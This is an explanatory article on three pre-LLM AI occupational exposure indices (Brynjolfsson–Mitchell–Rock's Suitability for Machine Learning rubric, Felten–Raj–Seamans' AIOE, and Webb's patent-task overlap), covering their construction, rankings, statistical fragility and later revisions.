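# AI exposure indices before large language models: Brynjolfsson–Mitchell–Rock, Felten–Raj–Seamans and Webb

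## What an exposure index measures, and the Suitability for Machine Learning rubric

An AI exposure index scores each occupation by how much its work overlaps with what artificial intelligence can do. Three indices covering almost all US occupations appeared between 2018 and 2021, before large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) came into wide use. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock had people rate work activities against a set of statements about machine learning in *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations* (2018). Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans linked AI applications to human abilities, and Michael Webb matched the words of patents to the words of job descriptions.

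All three indices treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks, some easier to hand to a machine than others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues credit this view to Autor, Levy and Murnane's *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), which examined whether a computer could perform each task in a job. The task descriptions come from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database. According to *Working with AI* (2025), a recent edition divides about 1,000 occupations into about 19,000 occupation-specific tasks and links those to about 2,000 detailed work activities that several occupations can share. To build an index from these data, a researcher needs a source of information on what AI can do, a way to link it to the work, and a rule for averaging the results for each occupation.

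An exposure score measures how much a job's tasks overlap with what the technology can do. The technology may replace workers in those tasks, help them, or do neither, so a high score is not a forecast of job loss. Employment can even grow when a machine makes part of a service cheaper, because customers may buy much more of it. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell (2017), in *What can machine learning do?*, point to air travel, where technology cut prices over the twentieth century while total spending and employment rose.

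Two statistics recur below. The standard deviation measures how spread out a set of scores is. If the scores form a bell curve, about two thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of the average. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two scores move together. At 1 they rise and fall in step, at −1 one falls as the other rises, and near 0 neither gives much information about the other.

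### What made a task suitable in 2017

Autor and colleagues had divided tasks into routine and nonroutine. Routine tasks, such as monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line, are those a machine can carry out by following explicit rules. Driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a personal check were nonroutine, because nobody knew how to write the rules down. On this account, computers replaced people in routine tasks and made them more productive at problem-solving and complex communication.

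Machine learning upset that division. In supervised learning, the dominant form in 2017, a program receives many examples of an input paired with the right output, such as medical records paired with diagnoses, and works out the connection without anyone stating the rules. The economist Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Mitchell therefore argued that extrapolating from earlier automation would be misleading, and proposed eight criteria of their own.

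Several criteria concern the problem and its data. The task should turn well-defined inputs into well-defined outputs, as when a lender reads a loan application and estimates the chance of default. Large digital sets of examples should exist, or someone should be able to create them. Goals and feedback should be clear, and the thing to be learned should not change quickly. Other criteria reflect what the systems of the time did badly. A suitable task tolerates some error and does not require long chains of reasoning that depend on common sense or wide background knowledge, a detailed explanation of how the decision was made, or special dexterity or mobility. According to the article, the dexterity and mobility criterion reflects the clumsiness of robots more than any weakness of learning algorithms.

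Most jobs include some tasks that pass these tests and others that fail them. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell found that a system could learn to help lawyers sort potentially relevant documents but would have a much harder time interviewing witnesses or devising a winning strategy. Reading medical images suited machine learning, while comforting patients did not. Contrary to the usual intuition about human strengths, parts of sales and design work were also a good fit. In sales, transcripts of online chats show which answers tend to lead to a purchase. Some design work was suitable if software could test each candidate design against a clear specification.

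### From 23 statements to one score per occupation

The *Science* article came with a more detailed list of 21 items, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues extended to 23 statements. Raters marked each statement from 1, "strongly disagree", to 5, "strongly agree". *The Potential Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (2023), which built a rival measure from patents, prints 21 of the statements, including "The task output is error tolerant", "Task is describable with rules" and "There is no need to explain decisions during task execution". Many are phrased negatively ("Task does not require complex, abstract reasoning"), so that agreement points towards suitability.

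The statement about rules and another, on whether the task is "highly routine and repeated frequently", add some of the old test of routineness to SML's new criteria. A task that people can do but cannot explain loses points on the statement about rules, even though machine learning had newly made it possible for machines to do tasks of this kind.

Crowd workers, paid small sums through the online platform CrowdFlower, rated the 2,069 detailed work activities, which was far less work than rating every task. Brynjolfsson (2020) reports ten raters per activity in a set of workshop slides, *Using Big Data to Understand the Workforce*. The research team took median ratings, which limit the influence of any one unusual rater, and averaged them into a score for each activity.

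From there the procedure is arithmetic. O\*NET links the activities to 18,156 tasks, and each task takes its score from the activity or activities behind it. The tasks belong to 964 occupations, and an occupation's SML is the average of its task scores, weighted by O\*NET's ratings of how important each task is:

occupation score = sum of (importance × task score) ÷ sum of importances

Take an imaginary occupation with three tasks that score 4.2, 3.5 and 2.7 and have importances of 5, 4 and 3. The weighted sum is 43.1, the importances add up to 12, and the occupation scores 3.59. (The summary table in the 2018 article lists 19,612 tasks and 966 occupations, slightly more than the text, and the article does not reconcile the counts.)

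Raters scored activities, not occupations or tasks in their settings. Each activity gets one score, which applies to every occupation that shares it. This keeps the ratings consistent and the cost low, but it also means that explaining a policy to a customer and explaining one to a frightened patient can count as the same work if O\*NET files both under one activity.

### Which occupations came out high and low

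| Highest scores | SML | Lowest scores | SML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concierges | 3.90 | Massage therapists | 2.78 |
| Mechanical drafters | 3.90 | Animal scientists | 3.09 |
| Morticians and funeral directors | 3.89 | Archeologists | 3.11 |
| Credit authorizers | 3.78 | Announcers, including those on public address systems | 3.13 |
| Brokerage clerks | 3.78 | Plasterers and stucco masons | 3.14 |

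Some of these rankings are easy to accept. Massage requires skilled manual work on a client who is present, and an article from MIT attributes the high scores of mechanical drafters and credit authorizers to repetition and routine. Economists, the audience for the 2018 article, scored 3.46, almost exactly the average.

The concierges are more contentious. Brynjolfsson defended their place in MIT Sloan's *Machine learning will redesign, not replace, work*, saying that services from companies like Google could do most of the job and were already doing it. *The Potential Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* suggests an explanation less favorable to the rubric. Only one of the rubric's statements concerns conversation with other people, so an occupation that consists largely of such conversation has its score lowered only slightly. Crowd workers may also have missed the nuances of dealing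 with guests. Both explanations could be true, and the score alone is not enough to tell them apart. The 2018 article does not explain the morticians' score, though handling the dead and consoling the bereaved would both seem to count against suitability under the 2017 criteria.

SML scores are only weakly related to pay. Their correlation with an occupation's percentile in the wage distribution is −0.14, so wages account for about 2 percent of the variation in scores. Their correlation with the percentile of the total wage bill (employment times wage) is 0.10. Brynjolfsson and colleagues took this as a sign that machine learning would affect a different part of the workforce from earlier automation, which had replaced routine office work and widened inequality. The emphasis had shifted by 2020, when Brynjolfsson's slides, which use a slightly revised set of 950 occupations, carried the headline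 that machine learning will affect "especially lower wage workers", a claim that the −0.14 correlation supports only weakly.

### How narrow the scale becomes

The rubric runs from 1 to 5. Task scores range from 2.38 to 4.48, with a standard deviation of 0.31. Occupation scores are closer together, with a standard deviation of 0.11, and the middle half lie between 3.40 and 3.50. Massage therapists are an outlier, scoring more than six standard deviations below the mean and 0.31 points below the next-lowest occupation.

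Averaging explains much of the narrow spread across occupations, because an occupation has about 19 tasks and their high and low scores cancel. Assigning tasks to occupations at random, 19 at a time, would still produce a standard deviation of about 0.07 across occupations. The actual figure is 0.11, so tasks within an occupation do resemble one another somewhat, and the index picks up real but small differences between jobs.

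The ranking is fragile because the scores differ so little. About 480 occupations lie within the 0.10 points between the quartiles, so near the middle a shift of 0.01 moves an occupation past nearly 50 others. If raters misjudge one statement by one point for every task in an occupation, perhaps because they do not know what the work involves, the occupation's score moves by 1/23, or about 0.04, since the 23 statements have equal weight. That is enough to move it roughly 200 places in a list of 964.

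The design makes shared mistakes likely. The same few raters judged an activity for every occupation that has it, and each activity is linked to almost nine tasks on average, so a misunderstanding about one common activity affects the scores of several jobs at once. Independent mistakes would do less harm, because an error on one task tends to offset an error on another.

Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, recalculated SML eight years later for 923 occupations and found the same narrow band, with a mean of 3.46, a standard deviation of 0.11 and a range from 2.83 to 3.91. They weighted every task equally because O\*NET's importance ratings were available for only 659 of the occupations. This choice hardly changed the distribution, and weighted and unweighted scores correlate at 0.986. The two scores still typically differ by nearly 0.02 points, a fifth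 of the distance between the quartiles.

SML scores can therefore support the claim that concierges are more exposed than plasterers, but little about how the occupations ranked 300th and 400th compare. Researchers who standardize the scores to compare them with other indices divide by 0.11, which increases the differences and the errors by the same factor.

### Why the authors expected redesign

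Brynjolfsson and colleagues put less weight on the ranking than on the variety of tasks within each job. They found that most occupations contain at least some tasks that suit machine learning, but few if any consist entirely of such tasks. They concluded that the debate should shift from automating whole jobs to redesigning them.

Suppose that a radiologist spends half the day reading images and half talking to patients and other doctors, and that each case needs both. Even if a machine can read the images for free, the number of cases stays the same as long as the hospital still has the radiologist spend half the day reading, because the hours for consultation set the limit. If the hospital gives the images to the machine and the radiologist spends the whole day on consultation, the number of cases can double. The gain comes from reorganizing the tasks that make up the job. Radiologists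 are Brynjolfsson's favorite example. O\*NET lists 27 tasks for them, including giving sedation, performing image-guided biopsies and advising on equipment.

Redesign also has a drawback for workers. Machine learning does best at tasks whose results are easy to measure. If machines take those tasks, the remaining work is harder to assess, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that pay for it then carries more risk for the worker.

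As evidence that tasks vary within jobs, the article reports a within-occupation standard deviation of 0.596, or 17.2 percent of the mean score. It treats this spread as a measure in its own right, because the wider the gap between a job's suitable and unsuitable tasks, the more there is to gain from separating them. The figure is hard to reconcile with the article's own summary table, where the standard deviation across all tasks is 0.31. The typical spread within occupations can hardly be nearly twice that, and the article does not state the basis for the larger figure. The table's numbers suggest a typical within-occupation spread of about 0.29. That is still more than two and a half times the spread between occupations, so the argument holds even with the lower figure, and two tasks in the same job usually differ far more than two jobs do.

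The claim that few jobs could be fully automated has weaker support. The article bases it on the share of each occupation's tasks that score above the 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of all tasks. But a tenth of tasks lie above the 90th percentile however capable machines are, so the chart could look the same whether machine learning handled nearly every task or almost none. SML ranks tasks against each other, and no point on the scale marks where a machine can do the work. The conclusion was reasonable in 2018, but it relied at least as much on the authors' knowledge of the technology as on the scores.

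### The limits the authors stated

The rubric covers only technical feasibility. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that it omits the economic, organizational, legal, cultural and societal factors that determine whether anyone adopts a system. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell had illustrated the difference a year earlier. Driverless trucks on city streets might require new traffic laws, liability rules and insurance regulations, while a call center could replace a human assistant with a virtual one and change little else. Firms also have reason to start where wages are high. Brynjolfsson's slides estimate that activities with both high suitability and easily measured results account for $713 billion in US wages. This figure indicates where the incentive lies and is not a prediction of lost pay.

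An exposure score also lacks the facts needed to forecast employment. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell name six: how directly the machine substitutes for the worker, how buyers respond to lower prices, whether the remaining tasks gain in value, what people do with higher incomes, how easily workers can enter the occupation, and how firms reorganize. Steele and Cruz give a numerical example of how much the relation between worker and machine matters. An office produces 10 reports with given amounts of software and analysts' time, and an AI upgrade then doubles the effectiveness of the software. Output rises to 13.3 reports if software and analyst depend heavily on each other, and to 14.8 if one easily replaces the other, in which case the analyst is also easier to do without. Both offices could have the same exposure score. Perhaps unsurprisingly, SML later proved worse than the index of Felten,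 Raj and Seamans at predicting which firms would advertise AI jobs.

The other stated limits concern time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues focused on relatively near-term opportunities and treated extensive physical activity as an obstacle to machine learning, which helps explain the low scores of massage therapists and plasterers. Better robots would change those scores even if the jobs stayed the same. The authors wrote that the rubric would need updating to keep up with the technology.

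Some of the rubric's assumptions are out of date. Steele and Cruz note that SML gives lower scores to high-stakes tasks, which more recent indices do not. They also examined about 1.9 million queries to Claude, Anthropic's language model, from one week in August 2025. They found heavy use for teaching, consulting and advising, where the rubric had assumed that humans had an advantage. In those activities, unlike most others, people used Claude more often to assist them than to do the whole task.

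## The AI Occupational Exposure index of Felten, Raj and Seamans

Felten, Raj and Seamans started from the technology, whereas the SML raters judged pieces of work. They took a list of AI applications, such as image recognition and translation, and linked each one to the human abilities it resembles. O\*NET rates how much every occupation depends on each of 52 abilities, which let them convert ability scores into occupation scores. They published a first version in 2018 and the AI Occupational Exposure index (AIOE) in 2021.

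### The 2018 version and its record of past progress

In *A Method to Link Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Occupational Abilities* (2018), Felten, Raj and Seamans estimated which occupations AI had changed most between 2010 and 2015. They measured progress in AI using systems' results on published tests, collected by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights nonprofit. Their December 2017 draft, *Linking Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Skills, Occupations, and Industries*, describes the procedure in detail.

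The EFF tracked 16 categories of AI. For each one, Felten, Raj and Seamans put the test results on a common logarithmic scale and used the slope to measure how fast performance had improved. Real-time video games had the steepest slope, at 0.271, followed by image recognition at 0.230. Language modeling, the prediction and imitation of human language, had a slope of only 0.0127. They assigned a slope of zero to seven categories, including conversation and writing computer programs, because the EFF had little or no data on them.

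Computer science PhD students and the authors then judged which abilities each category affects. An occupation's score was the sum of the effects on its abilities, weighted by how important and prevalent each ability is in the job. In the draft, airline pilots, physicists and surgeons had the highest scores. Fashion models had the lowest score and telemarketers the second lowest. When the authors simulated progress in video games alone, pilots and surgeons took the top two places, which helps explain their high overall scores.

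Felten, Raj and Seamans checked the scores against the Bureau of Labor Statistics' scheduled revision of its occupational descriptions, since a job changed by AI was more likely to need a new description. Three of the ten most affected occupations in the draft were due for one, and none of the ten least affected were. Across all occupations the correlation was 0.0735, which is statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.04), but the score accounts for only about half of one percent of the variation. Descriptions also change for reasons unrelated to AI, so the check gives the method only weak support.

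The early evidence on pay was inconsistent. The draft reported a correlation of −0.17 between the scores and wage changes from 2010 to 2016, with a warning against reading too much into it. Two years later, in *The Occupational Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2019) used a new measure, AI Occupational Impact, and found a small positive change in wages in affected occupations and no change in employment. Occupations that require more software skills accounted for most of the wage result. Among higher-income occupations, AI impact was associated with growth in both employment and wages, and they concluded that AI could widen the gap between high- and low-paid work. The change of sign suggests that the average effect on wages was small enough to depend on how they measured it.

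### Building the 2021 index

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, kept the chain from applications to abilities to occupations but rebuilt most of its links. They chose the ten applications for which the EFF had recorded progress since 2010:

- abstract strategy games, such as chess
- real-time video games
- image recognition
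- visual question answering, which means recognizing events and relationships in a picture
- image generation
- reading comprehension
- language modeling
- translation
- speech recognition
- instrumental track recognition, which concerns recorded music

The authors believed the list covered the most likely and most common uses, but did not present it as complete. It has no entry for writing software or controlling robots.

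Ten applications and 52 abilities make 520 pairs. Crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk answered a survey about how related the two members of each pair are, and the authors turned the answers into a relatedness score from 0 to 1. An ability's exposure is the sum of its ten scores:

Aⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢⱼ

Here xᵢⱼ is the relatedness of application i to ability j, and Aⱼ is the exposure of ability j. An ability that scored 0.5 with every application would have an exposure of 5.

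The next step is a weighted average for each occupation k:

AIOEₖ = Σⱼ (Aⱼ × Lⱼₖ × Iⱼₖ) ÷ Σⱼ (Lⱼₖ × Iⱼₖ)

L is the prevalence of the ability in the occupation (O\*NET calls it the level) and I is its importance. O\*NET rates prevalence on a scale up to 7 and importance on a scale up to 5, so Felten, Raj and Seamans divide each rating by its maximum to give the two equal influence. For chief executives, oral comprehension has a prevalence of 4.88 and an importance of 4.5, which give it a weight of about 0.63. Static strength has a prevalence of 0, so its weight is 0 and it does not affect the average.

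Felten, Raj and Seamans calculate scores for 832 detailed occupations, which they merge into 774 to match other official statistics. They then standardize the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a negative AIOE means below-average exposure, not that AI has a negative effect on the job.

### What changed from 2018

The 2021 index is forward-looking. It no longer weights AI applications by how quickly they improved in the 2010s, so it does not depend on the patchy records of progress that had given conversation no weight. As a result, the scores also do not rise when AI improves, and they cannot show when AI will affect an occupation.

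Felten, Raj and Seamans also added the denominator in the second formula. Without it, an occupation that draws on many abilities gets a high total because there is more to add up. Suppose, for example, there are only two abilities, with exposures of 6 and 2.

| Toy example | Weight on ability with exposure 6 | Weight on ability with exposure 2 | Unscaled total | Total weight | Scaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
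| Occupation A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 | 5.2 |
| Occupation B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 6.4 | 1.6 | 4.0 |

B leads before scaling and A leads after it, although both use the more exposed ability to the same degree.

Felten, Raj and Seamans illustrate the effect of scaling with two real occupations, surgeons and physicists. Before scaling, surgeons were 3.28 standard deviations above the mean and ranked third, and physicists were 3.14 above and ranked fourth. Physicists rely on a fairly small set of mostly cognitive abilities, and after scaling they were still 1.35 standard deviations above the mean, in 61st place. Surgeons need cognitive, physical, psychomotor (movement and coordination) and sensory abilities, and they fell to 0.05 standard deviations below the mean, in 387th place.

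Whether scaling is an improvement depends on the question. The scaled score suits a study of what share of a job's demands overlaps with AI. But a surgeon's need for steady hands doesn't reduce how much AI could help with a diagnosis, so the unscaled total might be better for studying how much AI could contribute to surgery.

### Which occupations came out high and low

| Rank | Most exposed | Least exposed |
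|---|---|---|
| 1 | Genetic counselors | Dancers |
| 2 | Financial examiners | Aerobics instructors and fitness trainers |
| 3 | Actuaries | Helpers of painters, paperhangers and plasterers |
| 4 | Purchasing agents (outside wholesale, retail and farm products) | Rebar and reinforcing iron workers |
| 5 | Budget analysts | Textile and garment pressers |
| 6 | Judges and magistrates | Helpers of brickmasons, stonemasons and tile setters |
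| 7 | Procurement clerks | Dining room attendants and bartender helpers |
| 8 | Accountants and auditors | Fence erectors |
| 9 | Mathematicians | Roofers' helpers |
| 10 | Judicial law clerks | Slaughterers and meat packers |

Desk jobs score highest because, as Felten, Raj and Seamans note, all ten AI applications relate most strongly to cognitive abilities. Surgeons and slaughterers both need dexterity and steady hands, but surgeons also need deductive reasoning and problem sensitivity. Surgeons are at the 52nd percentile of exposure and slaughterers are at the 2nd. Physical work scores low largely because of the choice of applications. Felten, Raj and Seamans wanted to isolate AI from robotics, so an index built from their list was very unlikely to place roofers near the top.

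Sensory abilities come next. Accountants and mathematical technicians both have 80 percent of their ability weight in cognitive abilities, yet accountants are at the 99th percentile and the technicians at the 68th. Felten, Raj and Seamans attribute the gap to the other 20 percent, which is 90.6 percent sensory for accountants and 52.6 percent sensory for the technicians. The rest is physical and psychomotor, and its share of total ability weight differs by less than 8 percentage points between the two occupations. Small differences in O\*NET's ratings can evidently move an occupation a long way up or down the ranking.

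Felten, Raj and Seamans also averaged the scores by industry and by county, weighted by employment. Among industries, securities, accounting, insurance and legal services scored highest, and support work for crop production scored lowest. Urban counties generally scored higher than rural ones, though several counties in mostly rural Iowa also scored high.

### How well the design choices hold up

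Giving every application the same weight is questionable when some overlap. Image recognition and visual question answering both involve understanding pictures, so abilities related to pictures may count nearly twice. Felten and colleagues chose equal weights for simplicity and to avoid arbitrary decisions, and found that the scores stay largely consistent when other sets of applications are used.

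A much harsher test comes from a later paper, *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2023), which gave language modeling a weight of 1 and the other nine applications a weight of 0. The new scores still had a correlation of 0.979 with the original AIOE. The weights therefore matter little for the ranking as a whole, which reduces the concern about double counting but also suggests that the index does little to distinguish between kinds of AI.

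The top of the ranking is more sensitive to the weights. Only four occupations are among the 20 most exposed in both versions: judges, arbitrators, clinical psychologists and postsecondary history teachers. Telemarketers lead the language-modeling list, and 14 of its 20 occupations are postsecondary teachers. The weights therefore matter for a list of the most exposed jobs, but much less for comparisons of broad groups of occupations.

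The crowd workers who rated relatedness may also know little about AI or about what O\*NET means by terms such as "flexibility of closure". Felten, Raj and Seamans repeated the exercise using only respondents with graduate degrees, or with degrees in computer science or engineering, and the matrix of relatedness scores remained consistent. Those respondents still came from the same online platform, so a comparison with outside experts is more informative. Engberg, Görg and colleagues (2024) report in *AI Unboxed and Jobs* that four computer scientists supplied the judgments for the 2018 matrix, and that the 2018 and 2021 indices have a correlation of 0.965. The 2018 scores in that comparison fall steeply as physical demands rise, which suggests that they include the later scaling. If so, replacing experts with crowd workers, and measured progress with equal weights, made little difference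 overall.

Neither check addresses a limitation in what the raters judged. They rated how closely an AI application relates to an ability, but a closely related application can still perform poorly, and the index does not account for this.

The sum also assumes that each application affects an ability independently. A system that recognizes speech, translates it and composes a reply could affect an interpreter's work more than the separate effects of the three applications added together. Felten, Raj and Seamans acknowledge this limitation but consider it infeasible to model the possible interactions. Rating each pair of applications against every ability would take 2,340 more scores, and larger combinations would take many more.

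Felten, Raj and Seamans take no position on whether AI replaces workers or helps them. In their telemarketing example, a language model could give a human caller prompts suited to each customer, or a bot could make the call, and the exposure score would be the same. This neutrality makes AIOE useful for studying when AI substitutes for labor, because the answer is not built into the measure. It also makes the index hard to validate, and they say that no clear benchmark exists. Their main outside evidence is a strong positive correlation between an occupation's AIOE and the demand for AI skills in its job postings. They also found that the scores remain relatively consistent over the short to medium term as O\*NET revises its occupational definitions.

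### Later revisions and continuing use

The language-modeling version needed only one new term in the first formula, a weight αᵢ for each application:

Aⱼ = Σᵢ αᵢxᵢⱼ

Higher-paid occupations tend to score higher on this version. In a follow-up paper, *Occupational Heterogeneity in Exposure to Generative AI*, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023) also produced a version for image generation, and suggested that highly educated, highly paid white-collar workers may be the most exposed to generative AI.

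Engberg and colleagues made the index vary over time again. Their dynamic version, DAIOE, has a value for each occupation in each year from 2010 to 2023. They measured how far the best results on AI tests advanced each year, multiplied that progress by the 2018 matrix, and added up the yearly changes. They dropped instrumental track recognition for lack of data.

Engberg and colleagues also addressed AIOE's lack of a separate measure of social interaction. Among jobs with similar cognitive and physical demands, those that require more social skill get higher AIOE scores. The researchers assume that work involving social interaction is harder for AI to replace, and cut the score of the most social occupation by 31 percent. In their overall ranking for 2023, proofreaders are first, mathematical technicians are third, and dancers are still last. Because the discount depends on a judgment about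 what customers will continue to want from other people, DAIOE is somewhat less neutral than AIOE about whether AI will replace workers.

Gulati (2025), in *Benchmarking the Future of Work*, likewise connects progress on AI benchmarks to the 52 abilities.

The 2021 scores remain in use alongside these revisions. Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), in *AI and Jobs*, used them to list the most and least exposed occupations when looking for signs of labor market disruption. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do*, compared several exposure scores, including these, with workers' actual use of generative AI. Depending on the score, exposure predicted 5 to 53 percent of the variation in adoption across occupations.

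Yu (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, related AIOE to working conditions in 754 US occupations. Occupations with higher AIOE had fewer hazards, less exposure to harsh environments, and less repetitive or tightly controlled work. The association shrank but did not disappear when Yu adjusted for physical demands, required preparation and wages, which indicates that much of it reflects the index's tendency to score desk jobs higher.

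## Webb's overlap between patents and job tasks

SML and AIOE both depend on the judgments of crowd workers. Michael Webb, an economist then at Stanford University, built an index that needs no raters. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (Webb 2019) compares patent titles, which usually state what an invention does, with O\*NET tasks, which state what a worker does. If the same actions appear in both, inventors are probably working on technology relevant to the job. The paper appeared in November 2019, and Webb revised it in January 2020.

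### From patent titles to an occupation's score

Webb counts a patent as AI if its title or abstract contains "supervised learning", "reinforcement learning", "neural network" or "deep learning". In a May 2019 draft, he also searched for "unsupervised learning" and "generative model", and found 16,485 AI patents in total.

A program then picks out the verbs in each title and the nouns they act on. "Method for diagnosing diseases" yields the pair (diagnose, disease). Webb leaves out the abstracts because their technical details would obscure what the invention is for. He also drops verbs such as "use" and "have", which express no capability.

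Patents and O\*NET often describe the same thing at different levels of detail. For example, a patent may mention mammals where a task mentions animals. Webb therefore replaces each noun with a broader category from WordNet, a Princeton University database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. An economist, for instance, falls under social scientist, then scientist, then person. Categories that are too specific exclude general words such as "animal", and using the fifth level of the hierarchy would lose more than a quarter of the verb–noun pairs in O\*NET. Webb uses the third level for the main results and finds similar results at the second, fourth and fifth.

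The score of a pair is its share of all the pairs in AI patent titles:

rⱼ = fⱼ ÷ Σⱼ fⱼ

Here fⱼ is the number of times pair j occurs. If pairs like (diagnose, condition) make up 0.1 percent of the total, each such pair in a job description scores 0.001. An occupation's exposure is a weighted average over all the pairs in its tasks:

Exposureₖ = Σₜ (wₜₖ × Σⱼ rⱼ) ÷ Σₜ (wₜₖ × nₜ)

The inner sum covers the pairs in task t, and nₜ is the number of those pairs. The weight wₜₖ combines O\*NET's ratings of how frequent, important and relevant the task is in occupation k.

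Webb illustrates the method with precision agriculture technicians, who use sensors and location data to manage farmland. O\*NET lists 22 tasks for them, and Webb reports the figures for six of those tasks.

| Task, shortened | Weight | Pairs, with their share of AI pairs in percent |
|---|---|---|
| Develop soil sampling grids or identify sites for testing soil characteristics | 0.050 | test characteristic 0.084; identify site 0.234; develop grid 0.050 |
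| Document and maintain records | 0.049 | maintain record 0 |
| Analyze geospatial data to determine agricultural implications | 0.048 | analyze data 0.469; determine implication 0.837 |
| Apply information to reduce environmental impacts | 0.048 | apply information 0; reduce impact 0.151 |
| Install, calibrate or maintain sensors and other equipment | 0.045 | maintain sensor 0 |
| Identify areas that need pesticide by analyzing data on insect movement | 0.038 | identify area 0.234; analyze data 0.469; determine movement 0.502 |

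Multiplying each pair's score by its task's weight and adding the results gives 0.134. Multiplying each task's weight by its number of pairs and adding the results gives 0.550. The average is 0.134 ÷ 0.550, or about 0.24 percent. This calculation uses only part of the table, and including the other 16 tasks would change the average.

The result means that, on average, a pair in these six tasks matches 0.24 percent of the pairs in AI patent titles. The scores are useful only for comparing occupations, not for estimating how much of a job AI can do. Because they are shares, they would stay the same if the number of AI patents doubled in every field at once.

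The score in this example also depends heavily on how the tasks are worded. "Determine implication", a phrase that could describe almost any analysis, supplies 30 percent of the weighted total. A task with three pairs counts three times as much as a task of equal weight with one. Averaging each task's pairs first would give 0.20 percent instead of 0.24. The program also extracted only "maintain sensor" from the task about installing, calibrating or maintaining sensors.

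### Which occupations came out high and low

Clinical laboratory technicians, chemical engineers, optometrists, power plant operators and dispatchers are at the top of Webb's ranking for AI. College instructors, performers, mail carriers and food preparation workers are near the bottom.

The patents' vocabulary helps explain the order. According to the May 2019 draft, the most frequent verbs in AI patent titles were recognize, predict, detect, identify, determine, control, generate and classify. These verbs' objects included faults, abnormalities, turbines and industrial plants. Laboratory technicians and plant operators do such tasks, while few patents concern teaching a class or performing on stage. Across occupations, AI exposure rose most strongly with the amount of nonroutine analytical work and had little relation to the amount of interpersonal work.

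Exposure to AI peaked at about the 90th percentile of the wage distribution. Webb scored robots and software in the same way, using different search terms to select the patents, and found that robot exposure was highest in low-wage jobs and software exposure in middle-wage jobs. In the draft, men worked in more exposed occupations than women at every age, for all three technologies.

Webb's method can be checked against a 2017 study of lawyers by Dana Remus and Frank Levy, who used interviews and billing records to judge whether automation would have a light, moderate or strong effect on each kind of legal work. Webb could match eight of their categories to O\*NET tasks. All six "light" categories, including negotiation, legal writing and court appearances, had an exposure of zero. Of the two "moderate" categories, legal analysis and strategy had a positive score and document drafting had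 zero. If any positive score counts as "moderate", Webb's method agreed with Remus and Levy on categories that made up 95.4 percent of the matched hours.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because a method that gave every category a zero would have agreed on 64 percent of the hours, and the rest of the agreement comes from a single category. The comparison also leaves out document review, the only category that Remus and Levy rated "strong", because Webb matched no O\*NET task to it. Webb assigned the pair "review documents" to drafting, and the pair scored zero. AI patents for document review exist, but their titles use phrases such as "providing electronic discovery" (searching digital files for evidence in a lawsuit). The omission has little effect on the estimate for lawyers, who billed only 3.6 percent of their hours to document review. It matters more for paralegals, who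 spend more of their time searching and organizing documents and less on advice and advocacy.

### The test on robots and software

AI was too new in 2019 for Webb to measure its effects on employment, but decades of data were available for robots and software. Webb compared occupations' exposure to each of these two technologies with changes in employment and wages from 1980 to 2010. He made the comparisons within industries, so a general decline in manufacturing cannot by itself explain why exposed manufacturing jobs did worse than less exposed ones.

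*The Potential Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* repeated the test with its own measure, AI Impact (AII), which compares the meaning of whole passages instead of matching pairs of words. The table shows the change associated with moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure. Each range covers several versions of the analysis with different adjustments.

| Outcome, 1980–2010 | Webb | AII method |
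|---|---|---|
| Robots: employment share | −9% to −18% | −9% to +18% |
| Robots: wages | −8% to −14% | −2% to −4% |
| Software: employment share | −7% to −11% | −3% to −10% |
| Software: wages | −2% to −6% | −4% to −7% |

The wage results and the software results have the same direction in both studies but differ in size. The employment result for robots is sensitive to the adjustments used. With the AII method, greater exposure to robots was associated with a gain in employment share before the researchers adjusted for workers' education. After that adjustment the estimate was negative, but it was statistically distinguishable from zero only when they also adjusted for wages. The article nevertheless reports that robots "led to" a 9 percent fall in employment, which is a stronger claim than these estimates support.

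Even where the studies agree, they show only an association. The US workforce became better educated over these 30 years, so jobs held by less-educated workers might have shrunk because fewer people were available to do them. Some work also moved abroad. Researchers can adjust for education and for how easily a job can be moved abroad, but other differences between exposed and unexposed occupations may remain. Inventors also respond to the labor market. If they develop machines for jobs where workers are scarce or expensive, conditions in those jobs affect patents as well as being affected by them.

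In *Technology and Labor Markets* (2025), Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues tried to solve this last problem by predicting the number of patents in each field from earlier breakthroughs in other fields. Breakthroughs in information storage, for example, led to new computing patents in the 1980s and 1990s. Liu and colleagues assume that the earlier breakthroughs were unrelated to conditions in the jobs that the later patents affected. If so, the predicted patents give a cleaner estimate of technology's effect on employment.

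Between 1850 and the early twenty-first century, with or without the correction, employment in an occupation one standard deviation above average in exposure grew 11 to 13 percentage points less over a decade than in one with average exposure. This makes it more credible that exposure caused the historical pattern Webb found, though the study uses a different measure and most of its period precedes robots. It also compares occupations with each other, so it cannot show whether technology raised or lowered total employment.

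### The projection for inequality

Webb then applied the historical estimates to the AI scores. If AI lowers wages in exposed occupations as robots and software appear to have done, wages near the 90th percentile will fall relative to those at the bottom. Webb estimated that the 90:10 ratio, the wage at the 90th percentile divided by the wage at the 10th, will fall by 4 or 9 percent, depending on the historical estimates used. Webb expects no effect on the top 1 percent.

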